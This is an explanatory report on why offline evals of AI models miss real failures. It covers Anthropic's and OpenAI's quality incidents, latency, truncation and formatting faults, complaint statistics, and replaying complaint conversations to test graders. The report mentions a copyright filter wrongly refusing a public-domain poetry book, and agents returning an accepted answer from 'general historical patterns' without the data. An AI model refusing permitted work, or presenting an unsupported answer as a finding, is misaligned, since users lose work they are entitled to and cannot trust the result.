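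Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evals. Even if the eval had used the live servers, the routing error would have been hard to detect in an overall score. Suppose normal servers give good answers 95% of the time and misconfigured ones 80%. If 0.8% of requests go to the misconfigured servers, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.12 percentage points. If 16% do, it falls by 2.4 points, which chance could easily produce in an eval of 200 cases.

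A team that sent the same 200 cases to each kind of server would instead compare 95% with 80%, a difference of more than four standard errors. To find this fault, the team has to know there are two kinds of server and test them separately, but it doesn't need a larger eval. Anthropic has since developed evals that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evals continuously on its production systems.

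Users noticed the problems first. Anthropic couldn't initially tell their reports from the usual complaints, and began investigating in late August, when reports had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change, because such changes were routine. Descriptions of specific symptoms eventually helped it separate the three faults.

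### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more problems, this time in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so an eval that called the model directly could have passed throughout.

The first began on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In internal evals, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The evals had detected the decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the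 default. It reversed the change on April 7.

The second problem came from a change meant to make old conversations cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. The change, which Anthropic released on March 26, was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn.

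Suppose an agent decides not to edit a file because another program depends on it. The user returns from lunch and asks it to continue. The agent can still see which files it changed, but it no longer has its reason for leaving that one alone, so it may edit the file and break the other program. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work from earlier requests, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

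This bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, and most tests don't pause that long. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

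The third change was an instruction to write less. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, the company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evals and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

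The three problems began at different times and affected different users, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a more systematic analysis by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research beforehand. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

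Laurenzo's method could also help a product team. By recording how many files an agent reads before its first edit, the team can detect a change in behavior even if nobody has graded the result.

Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of evals on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found the length limits still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. The shop could settle such a question about its own assistant by recording the exact instructions the live product sends to the model.

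### OpenAI's search for faults in Codex

Complaints can have several small causes rather than one large one. In autumn 2025, users said that Codex had become worse, although OpenAI saw no clear problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team spent a week testing possible explanations and found several small causes.

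- Some older hardware performed slightly worse. OpenAI found this by running evals on each type of hardware and by looking for patterns in when users stopped using Codex. It removed the hardware.
- When a conversation nearly filled the space available, Codex replaced it with a summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, and more sessions were using them.
- A bug in how the software selected tokens could make an answer change language in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

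The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature switches to leave fewer combinations to check. A new feedback command linked each report to the conversation and the exact hardware that ran it, and engineers were soon sorting through over 100 reports a day.

Even this search may have missed a fault that Fitch, a Codex user, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Fitch says the fault entered Codex on October 1, 2025, and remained until a report in January 2026. It reportedly occurred only in released versions on certain computers and gave no obvious error message. This is one user's account, but developers who test only the version on their own machines could easily miss such a fault.

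### The same model in different accounts

A model can also behave differently because of what a product has stored about the user. An eval usually starts with an empty history, while many chat products save facts about users or draw on their earlier activity.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested how much this matters. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who logged in to their own accounts and pasted in 13 questions, each in a new chat. Nine questions asked for recommendations, such as which films to watch or restaurants to try. Two came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and two from a benchmark of moral judgment. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs.

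Answers to all nine recommendation questions varied more in people's accounts than through the API. When the researchers asked for companies the user might like, 93% of API responses included Tesla, compared with 35% of responses in people's accounts. People like different companies and a good personalized reply should reflect that, so this variation isn't evidence of worse answers. Variation on the academic questions is more worrying because each has one right answer. On one of them, the answers participants received covered all four choices, including some that never appeared in the API tests.

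To test more questions, the researchers simulated ten users by adding either a real person's past conversation or an invented profile to 514 MMLU questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with an added conversation that it hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. With an added profile, the figure was 13%. Gemini consistently scored lower with either addition than without one. The added text was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so it may have distracted the models more than a well-designed memory feature would.

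The study can't show how often personalization causes errors, because the researchers deliberately chose benchmark questions whose answers already varied, and half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. Consumer apps also add their own instructions and use their own settings, so memory may not account for the whole difference between an account and the API. The models in the study are now old. The results do show that a score from an empty API session may not describe what a logged-in user gets.

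Stored information could cause a more direct mistake in the shop's assistant. Suppose a customer returned shoes in March and a coat in June. A week after returning the coat, the customer asks, "Where's my refund?" The assistant finds the shoe return in the customer's history and says that the shop paid the refund three months ago. The stored test case contains only the coat, so the assistant can't make this mistake in the eval. The shop could create test accounts with several past orders, an unfinished return and an outdated address, then ask the same questions from each.

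### Waiting for an answer

Grading a stored answer doesn't measure how long the answer took, and delay can change what people think of identical text. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports this effect on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. From March 2026, when a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random between writing a new answer and reusing a stored one. New answers appeared gradually, and stored ones were meant to look similar, but the site's software cut the pauses short. The typical stored answer finished in 0.3 seconds.

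When visitors judged the same 265 texts both ways, the texts won 57% of votes, excluding ties, when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the sudden version superficial or incorrect. A text-only eval would have given both versions the same score, so it would not have detected the display fault that halved the texts' share of votes.

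People dislike sudden text, but they are also less likely to continue a conversation after a longer wait. In a separate analysis of 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about one or two minutes. To separate the effect of delay from the effect of harder questions, they also examined slowdowns caused by busy servers and got a similar result. In a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, slower answers also made people less likely to continue.

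Votes on compar:IA showed no clear effect of these longer waits. A comparison also can't reveal a delay that affects both answers, so a team that relies on side-by-side preferences could approve a much slower system with no sign of the delay in its scores.

Some experiments have found benefits from a short delay. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a controlled wait before the first word. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 seconds did. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though long waits sometimes frustrated people.

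*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found the opposite in conversations with virtual agents. Longer delays made the agents seem less competent and less engaging, and 33 of 54 participants disliked the ones that took 6.5 seconds to respond. People probably expect quick replies in conversation but tolerate a longer wait when they ask for a piece of writing. Participants in both experiments had also agreed to complete a task, whereas a customer can close the chat. The shop shouldn't add delays to make its assistant seem thoughtful.

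Average response time can hide long waits. Suppose the shop's agent makes ten requests to other systems for each reply, and each request has a 1% chance of stalling for 30 seconds. The average reply takes only three seconds longer, but about one reply in ten has at least one stall:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The shop should therefore report the time within which 95% or 99% of replies finish, as well as the average. It should also measure how long the customer's task takes to finish. Codex users complained that tasks took longer, although Tibo found that response times had generally improved. In some sessions, the model was retrying failed steps and allowing more time for each attempt, so a task could take longer even if each response was quick.

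### Cut-off answers and broken formatting

A correct answer doesn't help the user if the important part is cut off. Most systems limit how much text a model can write, partly to control costs, and the live limit may be lower than the one used in the test. For example, a customer with three problems needs a long reply. If the app cuts it off before answering the third, which is where to send a parcel, the customer doesn't get that answer, but the text they did receive could still score 1.0 for faithfulness.

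*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On a math test, the newer GPT-3.5 wrote longer explanations and was more accurate overall, but it sometimes reached the length limit before it gave an answer. Providers usually report why a model stopped writing, so a team can count these cut-off responses without reading them.

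The same study started a public dispute about formatting. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the models 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent each response directly to a website that tests solutions. The share of GPT-4's responses that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse at programming.

The June version of GPT-4 had started putting a line of Markdown, marks that tell software how to display text, before and after its code. A chat window uses these lines to show the code in a box, but the testing website tried to run them as part of the program and rejected it. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. On 50 problems, chance could explain an improvement of that size, but there was no sign of a decline.

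The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. They also criticized the study for not checking whether the code was correct, which the paper now does. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a similar objection from Willison about the formatting marks. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

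Both sides had a point. Someone who copied code from ChatGPT's window would hardly have noticed the marks, and may have got better code than before. But if a company's software ran GPT-4's responses automatically, most of them would have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. The company could fix the problem by removing the marks before running the code, but it would first have to notice them. If an eval removes the marks before grading and the product doesn't, the eval would miss the failure.

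In another test in the study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put GPT-4 inside a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. When asked whether two people were Democrats or Republicans, the March version correctly found that both were Democrats, but it didn't write the answer in the form the program required, so the program returned an error. Only 1.2% of the March version's final answers exactly matched the expected ones, compared with 37.8% for the June version. A person reading the model's own text would have passed some answers that the program rejected.

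The shop's assistant can easily have smaller faults of this kind. A table of delivery dates may look fine on a computer but be unreadable on a phone, and an email may show asterisks where there should be bold text. A link to a returns form may be correct in the model's answer but broken in the app. To find these problems, a grader has to see the reply as it was displayed.

### How much do the interface and style matter?

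Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI chat products and received 388 responses. Respondents rated nine possible reasons for using each product from 1 to 5. For ChatGPT, interface design scored highest, at 4.06, while response speed scored 3.86 and answer quality 3.55. For Claude, answer quality scored 3.80 and the interface 3.47, so users don't rank these reasons the same way for every product.

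Respondents could also describe their main frustrations. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned invented facts, 26 mentioned refusals or other content restrictions, 17 mentioned lost context, such as forgotten instructions, 15 mentioned usage limits, and 14 mentioned slow responses. Excessive length and failures to follow instructions, including instructions about format, each came up 13 times. Some of these problems could come from either the model or the surrounding software. When an instruction is forgotten, for example, the model may have missed it or the app may have deleted it.

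The survey can't show how much a better interface would increase satisfaction. Respondents came mainly from technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% used AI chat products daily. The ratings measured why people chose a product, and someone who thinks all the leading products give good answers may choose based on the interface. The researchers also sorted the comments without checking whether different readers would sort them the same way. The shop's customers, who have no choice of assistant, may care much more about getting the right refund than about the design of the chat window.

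### End-to-end tests and live measurement

An end-to-end test uses the product as a customer would. For the shop, a program could sign in to a test account, type a question into the live app, and save the displayed reply and how long it took to appear. The program can also check the shop's database to see whether any order change reported in the reply was made. The test account needs its own orders so the program doesn't refund or cancel a real customer's purchase.

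The shop can locate faults by running the same cases directly on the model and through the app. Suppose 188 of the 200 answers pass directly and 170 pass through the app. Of the cases that changed, 20 that passed directly fail through the app, and two that failed directly pass. Staff find that the app cut off nine of those 20 answers, the live search supplied outdated help pages for seven, and four timed out. A better model might not fix any of these. Some differences between runs occur by chance, so the shop should repeat the changed cases before it looks for a cause.

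End-to-end tests are slower than direct ones, and a failure in one can have many causes. The shop should keep the direct test for comparing instructions and models, then run the full test before a release. It can also choose conditions likely to expose faults in the surrounding software, such as a long conversation or a customer who returns after a break. If developers can change the software's clock, they can test an hour-long pause without waiting.

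No test can cover every combination of phone, account history, server and time of day, so some faults will appear only in production. The table gives the easiest method likely to reveal each fault.

| Fault | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The app cuts off replies or displays them badly | An end-to-end test that grades the displayed reply |
| The live search uses last month's help pages | An end-to-end test with the production search |
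| The assistant forgets its reasoning after an idle hour | An end-to-end test that includes the pause |
| The assistant confuses a customer's old and new orders | An end-to-end test from an account with several orders |
| A few servers give bad answers | Live results for each server |
| Replies become slow on busy evenings | Live response times for each hour |
| An update fails on one model of phone | Live errors for each device and app version |

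Live measurement can start with checks that don't require a judge. The shop can count replies that reached the length limit, tool calls that the software couldn't read, and answers that took more than a minute. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. These tests would also be useful on live answers, but the shop would have to allow for customers who write in other languages.

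These counts can't show whether a well-formed answer is correct. To check that, the shop can regularly send questions with known answers through the live service. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, an average of only 1.6 out of 200 questions will reach one, so the shop or its provider should test each type of server where possible. The program should also start a new session for each question, because sticky routing may send all the questions in one session to the same healthy server.

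The shop should also record which model, instructions, app version and help pages produced each answer, and which server if the provider reveals it. When a customer complains, staff can find other answers produced under the same conditions and see whether they failed too. A dated list of every change, including routine ones to servers and help pages, would let staff see what changed shortly before complaints began to rise.

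## How far can complaints be trusted?

A rise in complaints doesn't always mean that the assistant has gotten worse. The weekly number depends on how often the assistant fails, how many of the affected customers report it, and how many people complain about something else:

C = F × r + E

The total number of complaints is rF + E, where F is the number of conversations in which the assistant failed, r is the share of those customers who complain, and E is the number of complaints about everything else, such as late couriers. If a shop's AI assistant fails in 1,000 conversations, one in ten of those customers complains, and there are 200 other complaints, the total is 300. The total would also be 300 if the assistant failed in 500 conversations and one in five of those customers complained.

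### Who complains and who leaves

Customers who leave without complaining are hard to count. Ratings are a poor guide to the share of failures that lead to complaints, because a customer who missed a refund deadline has more reason to write in than a customer prompted for a thumbs-up has to respond. The shop can estimate this share by having staff read 1,000 random conversations and check whether the customers in the failed ones complained. If staff find 100 failures and ten of those customers complained, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 17.5%. A hundred complaints about bad answers could therefore reflect about 600 to 1,800 failures.

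The share of affected users who complain also varies between groups. In the earlier example, the assistant failed in 200 conversations with German speakers and 288 with everyone else. Suppose the complaint form is only in English, so one in 100 of the affected German speakers uses it and one in ten of the others does. The shop then gets two complaints from German speakers and about 29 from everyone else.

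Some failures are also easier to notice than others. A customer notices immediately when a reply freezes halfway. If the assistant gives the wrong return deadline, the customer may not find out for weeks, and may then blame the shop's staff.

Making it easier to complain also raises the number of complaints. When OpenAI investigated the complaints about Codex, it publicized the feedback command to get enough reports to spot anomalies in any group of servers, according to Tibo. A team that compared the totals before and after such a change could mistake the extra reports for evidence that the model had got worse.

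### Why an unchanged assistant can seem worse

Complaints that a model has declined often follow a pattern. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, describes people agreeing for a week or two that a new model is incredible, then suspecting the company of quietly cutting costs. Others reply that users are only noticing limitations they had missed. Willison wrote in August 2025 that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, though he was responding to a fault that Anthropic had just confirmed.

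Fading novelty is one possible explanation. People first compare a new model with the old one and are impressed by what it adds. A few weeks later they expect good answers, so they pay more attention to the mistakes.

Luck can also make an assistant seem to have gotten worse. Suppose an assistant has a constant 90% chance of succeeding at each task, and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. About 12% of users will have a perfect first week, and they are likely to be the most enthusiastic. In the second week, 88% of them will see at least one failure. Over a month, about 16% of all users will have at least one week in which a quarter or more of their tasks fail, and they will probably remember that week better than the others.

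People may also give an assistant harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones. If hard tasks rise from 20% to 50% of someone's requests, the assistant's failure rate for that person rises from 9% to 15%. Tibo found a similar change in how people used Codex. Sessions had stayed about the same length, but users were connecting more tools to the agent, and OpenAI's evals favored simple setups.

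Other people's posts can make users see an ordinary mistake as a sign of decline and make them more likely to report it. If a popular post raises the shop's complaint rate for bad answers from 10% to 15%, 1,000 failures produce 150 complaints instead of 100, and the weekly total rises from 300 to 350. Chance would rarely cause an increase that large, so the shop could conclude that something had broken when only the reporting had changed. Reading a random sample of conversations from before and after the post would show whether failures had increased.

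### Asking the same questions every day

Independent testers have tried to settle such disputes by giving a model the same tasks every day. NinjaHawk began testing Claude Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after its release in September 2026. In a trial of 2,336 exam questions, the model got about 97% always right or always wrong, so those questions would rarely reveal a small change in the model. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time.

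Accuracy on these questions was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after. Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk had set in advance. The last fall was 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. A large decline on these questions is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

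The test also kept the version of Claude Code and its settings fixed. This was a good way to isolate changes in the model and its servers, but it would have missed a fault in a later version of Claude Code, which is where Anthropic found the problems of spring 2026.

Detecting a small change in pass rate takes many test cases. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, only a change of about 13.8 points or more is statistically significant. With 1,400 tasks, or roughly four weeks of tests, a change of 2.3 points is enough. In early 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. Users who complained in that period may have noticed a real change, though the drop alone doesn't establish its cause.

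People who watch a tracker every day will also see false alarms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's result with a 90% confidence interval. Even if an agent never changed, about nine or ten of the 95 intervals would miss its true pass rate. A screenshot posted on one of those days could start a new round of complaints.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

Much less is known about the complaints that followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that praise turned to complaints within days. Users writing in Chinese seemed the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The item suggests that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

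The 快科技 headline says that OpenAI had begun to fix the problem, but the item quotes no statement from the company. Some users said a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software had helped a little. That is weak evidence, since people who expect a fix may see an improvement in a few lucky answers. The item also recommends a web page meant to identify a GPT model from patterns in the random numbers it generates. Such a test could provide better evidence of rerouting than users' impressions, but 快科技 doesn't report how often it names the wrong model. No independent daily measurements of Astra from those weeks seem to be available, so the complaints remain unexplained.

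In November, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll on the technology site Android Authority. Of more than 1,200 voters, just over 60% said Google's Gemini had gotten worse in recent months, just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% didn't use it.

If the voters had been a random sample of Gemini users, chance would have moved the 60% by only about 3 points either way. But readers chose whether to vote, and the poll followed discussions on Reddit about Gemini getting "dumber". Suppose only 20% of the readers who saw the poll thought that Gemini had declined, but they were six times as likely to vote as everyone else. Their share of the votes would be

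(0.20 × 6) / (0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 1) = 60%

More votes wouldn't correct this. The poll also had no option for people who thought Gemini had improved. Even a perfect sample would have measured only what users believed, and any of the reasons above could lead them to believe Gemini had declined.

The poll doesn't show that Gemini stayed the same either. Some comments beneath it are specific enough to test. For example, one reader estimated that answers had become about five times less comprehensive. Anyone who had saved Gemini's earlier answers could check this by sending the same prompts again and having people compare the two sets without knowing which was newer.

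### When users were right

Several waves of complaints had a real cause, including those that prompted Anthropic's investigations in 2025 and 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users said it was worse than its predecessor. Samaa TV quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining that the software that chose a model for each request had been down for part of the day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

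Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, records another case. On May 15, OpenAI was investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. It applied a fix about eight hours later and declared the incident over on May 17. The notice doesn't give a cause, but OpenAI evidently found something to correct.

Users can be right about a symptom and wrong about its cause. Many suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money when demand was high. In its 2025 account, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and blamed only bugs. The suspicion was closer to the truth in 2026, when one cause of the problems users reported was Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort, although the company said it did this to shorten waits.

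Complaints can also outlast a fault. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* cites a post from May 12, three weeks after Anthropic's last fix, whose author still thought that Opus 4.7 had become inexplicably worse. Lingering suspicion might explain the post, but so might the elevated errors that Anthropic had reported for three earlier days that month. Without the conversations behind the complaint, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

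### Finding a small fault among 300 complaints

If customers complain independently, a weekly count that averages 300 typically varies by chance by about √300, or 17. Most ordinary weeks will have between 266 and 334 complaints. Suppose an app update cuts off replies in 80 conversations and one affected customer in ten complains. The eight extra complaints would bring an average week's total to 308, too small a rise to notice. To push the total above the usual range, the fault would have to affect about 340 conversations.

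Waiting doesn't help much, because chance variation accumulates too. After ten weeks, the fault has added 80 complaints to an expected 3,000, but a total that size typically varies by 55 through chance alone. The excess would take about 20 weeks to stand out.

The shop can find the fault much sooner if it counts complaints separately for each app version or symptom. In the table, all eight extra complaints come from one app version and are about a reply that stops mid-sentence.

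| What the shop counts | Usual week | Week with the fault | Probability of a count that high by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All complaints | 300 | 308 | about 1 in 3 |
| Complaints from that app version | 4 | 12 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Complaints about replies that stop mid-sentence | 1 | 9 | about 1 in 900,000 |

Complaints about an unusual symptom are especially useful because there are normally almost none. Even if half the customers wrote only "your bot is useless", five complaints about unfinished sentences would occur by chance in only about one week in 270. A distinctive symptom can also help confirm a cause. For example, OpenAI matched reports of Codex switching languages mid-sentence to a bug it had already found.

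Tracking complaints in many categories creates false alarms, as searching for weak slices does. If the shop tracks 50 categories that each get four complaints in a usual week, and investigates any that reach 12, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. That is a reasonable number to accept in order to find a fault in its first week.

Real complaint counts usually vary more than these calculations assume, because one courier strike or popular post can prompt dozens of complaints. The shop should use its own past weeks to decide what is normal. It should also divide each count by the number of conversations, since an app version that gains users will draw more complaints even if it works as well as before.

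### Sorting complaints

A complaint can help judge the eval once staff have established what happened. To do that, they need to read the whole conversation and check it against the order records and the policy in force that day. The shop's 300 complaints might divide as follows.

| Type | Example | Complaints |
|---|---|---:|
| Confirmed failure | The assistant gave the wrong return deadline | 100 |
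| Disagreement with an intended policy | It refused to change a delivery address without an identity check | 60 |
| Preference | The customer wanted shorter replies | 40 |
| Failure elsewhere | The courier lost the parcel | 70 |
| Not enough information | "Useless", with no conversation attached | 30 |

A reply that the app cut off belongs in the first row even if the model wrote it correctly, because the customer was using the whole product. Many of the other complaints are consistent with an accurate eval. The eval should pass the refusal to change the address, even if the customer was furious, because the same refusal would stop a thief from redirecting someone else's parcel. If the team counted it as a failure, developers might weaken the identity check to reduce complaints.

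The refusal was correct, but the answer was incomplete if the assistant didn't explain how to confirm the customer's identity. In that case, staff should record both the correct decision and the missing explanation.

Similar complaints about refusals can reflect either disagreement with a policy or a defect. The AI Downside's "Responsible AI at Work" (2026) collected several from the forum Hacker News. In one, Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because the character is under copyright, although three competing chatbots complied. If Anthropic intends Claude to refuse such requests, the complaint is a disagreement with its policy. In another, a copyright filter blocked a book of poetry. According to a commenter, the book had entered the public domain in the United States on January 1, 2026, and nobody had updated the filter. If so, the refusal was a defect, because the policy's reason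 for blocking the book no longer applied.

A single wave of complaints can also contain several types. Repairing GPT-5's model selector fixed a real failure, but it couldn't satisfy users who preferred GPT-4o. Objections to policy and preferences still deserve attention. Anthropic intentionally lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, then reversed the change because users said they would rather have a more intelligent default and choose less effort for simple tasks.

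The people who built the assistant may be tempted to classify complaints about its failures as matters of preference, so someone outside the team who can't see the eval's scores should sort the complaints. A second person can independently sort 50 of the same complaints, and any disagreements can show where the definitions are unclear. Existing labels can't safely replace this sorting, because a support agent may mark a complaint as resolved when the customer has only stopped writing. Developers similarly dismiss GitHub's alerts for reasons other than a false alarm.

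Staff should also not treat the 30 unclear complaints as unfounded. Depending on what happened in those conversations, failures make up between 33% and 43% of the total. The shop can narrow that range by automatically attaching the conversation to each complaint.

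## How do you test an eval on real complaints?

Once staff confirm that the assistant failed a customer, they know the eval should fail that conversation. The shop can then test its eval by replaying the conversations behind complaints in two ways. In rescoring, the grader scores the answer the customer received. In regeneration, the current assistant writes a new answer to the same conversation prefix, which is the real conversation up to and including one of the customer's messages.

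Rescoring tests the grader, and regeneration tests whether the assistant still fails. The main result of rescoring is the catch rate:

catch rate = confirmed failures that the grader marks as failures / all confirmed failures

### Collecting the conversations

Complaint conversations contain names, addresses and order details, so when a customer complains, the shop should ask for permission to use the conversation. According to hamel.dev, real conversations that users have agreed to share are the best material. If the team can't get permission, people who already have access to the data can review it, or someone can remove the personal details, with invented conversations as a last resort.

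Removing personal details from a complaint can also remove the evidence of the failure. Suppose a customer mentions an old address and a new one, and the assistant sends the parcel to the old one. If software replaces both with "[address]", nobody can tell that the assistant chose wrongly. Using two different invented addresses instead would protect the customer and keep the mistake visible. Redaction software also misses some personal details, so a person should check the result.

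A transcript is enough for rescoring if it includes everything the grader normally receives. Regenerating the response requires a fuller record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves a record each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each record holds the input, the output, the model version and the settings that control how the model picks its words. The software removes secrets before it stores anything. Saving a record takes about 23 millionths of a second, so it adds very little delay.

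The shop should also store the help pages that the search retrieved, the reply as the app displayed it, and the time each step took. If the assistant passes a customer to a staff member, hamel.dev advises continuing to record until the problem is solved or the session ends, because many failures happen at the handoff.

Chawla and Koul warn that replay may go wrong if a step depends on something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database. Suppose a customer asked on day 29 of a 30-day return period, and the assistant wrongly refused the return. If the shop replays the question two weeks later with the current date, a refusal is correct. The replay has to restore the date, the order's status and the help pages as they were when the customer asked.

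### Confirming failures and choosing controls

Two staff members who don't know the eval's verdict should separately confirm each failure, using the same checks they use to sort complaints. Anthropic describes a good test case as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so if the two disagree about a conversation, they probably need a clearer rule before anyone can use it to judge a grader.

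hamel.dev suggests noting the first thing that went wrong, since later errors often follow from it, and recording faults anywhere in the product without trying to explain them yet. Developers shouldn't do this alone. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, one practitioner described test sessions in which the technical staff saw a bug and the user was delighted with the result.

A grader that failed every answer would have a perfect catch rate, so the shop also needs controls, which are similar conversations that drew no complaint. For each complaint, it can pick a conversation from the same week with the same language, type of request and approximate length. Most customers who get a bad answer don't complain, so staff also need to check the controls and replace any in which the assistant failed. The grader's false alarm rate is the share of the final controls that it marks as failures.

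### Rescoring the original answers

The grader should use the same instructions, inputs and pass mark as in the eval. An LLM judge's verdicts vary, so the shop could score each answer three times and take the majority verdict. The shop should choose that rule before seeing any results.

Rescoring is the more reliable of the two tests for checking whether the grader recognizes a failure, because it doesn't depend on making the assistant fail again. It also takes little effort.

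### Regenerating answers

hamel.dev calls regeneration "N-1 testing" and finds that it often works better than simulating the whole conversation, because the earlier messages are real. It is also less flexible. A recorded customer can't react to a new answer, so the replay has to stop after one reply. It should also use a copy of the order database, or it might issue a second refund.

One new answer proves little. If the assistant fails one time in five on a particular prefix, a single regeneration will miss the failure 80% of the time. Ten regenerations will all miss it only about 11% of the time:

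0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Even after ten good answers, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often recorded failures recur. They collected 536 failures by teams of agents carrying out tasks on the web. When they reran a whole task, the same failure recurred 68% of the time, and only 41% of the failures recurred in all three attempts. When they instead kept the recorded steps before the failure fixed and let the agents continue from there, the figures rose to 81% and 52%. The gain grew with the number of recorded steps, from about 10 percentage points with two or three steps to about 26 points with at least nine.

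The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but that doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that tiny rounding differences depend on how many requests the provider's servers are processing together. The paper's software therefore reports how often a replayed agent takes the recorded action. Outside services can also respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered the first time.

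A rerun that avoids the original failure may fail in a different way. Almost a third of the full reruns didn't repeat the original failure, but only 6.9% of the tasks were solved within three attempts. The shop should check for the old mistake and also grade each new answer on whether it would help the customer.

A success also doesn't show that anyone has fixed the fault. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. In another case, agents had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they never found the weather records. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns. Anyone who compared only the final answers would have concluded that the agents now worked. These results come from difficult benchmark tasks and a single model, so the shop's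 own rates could be very different.

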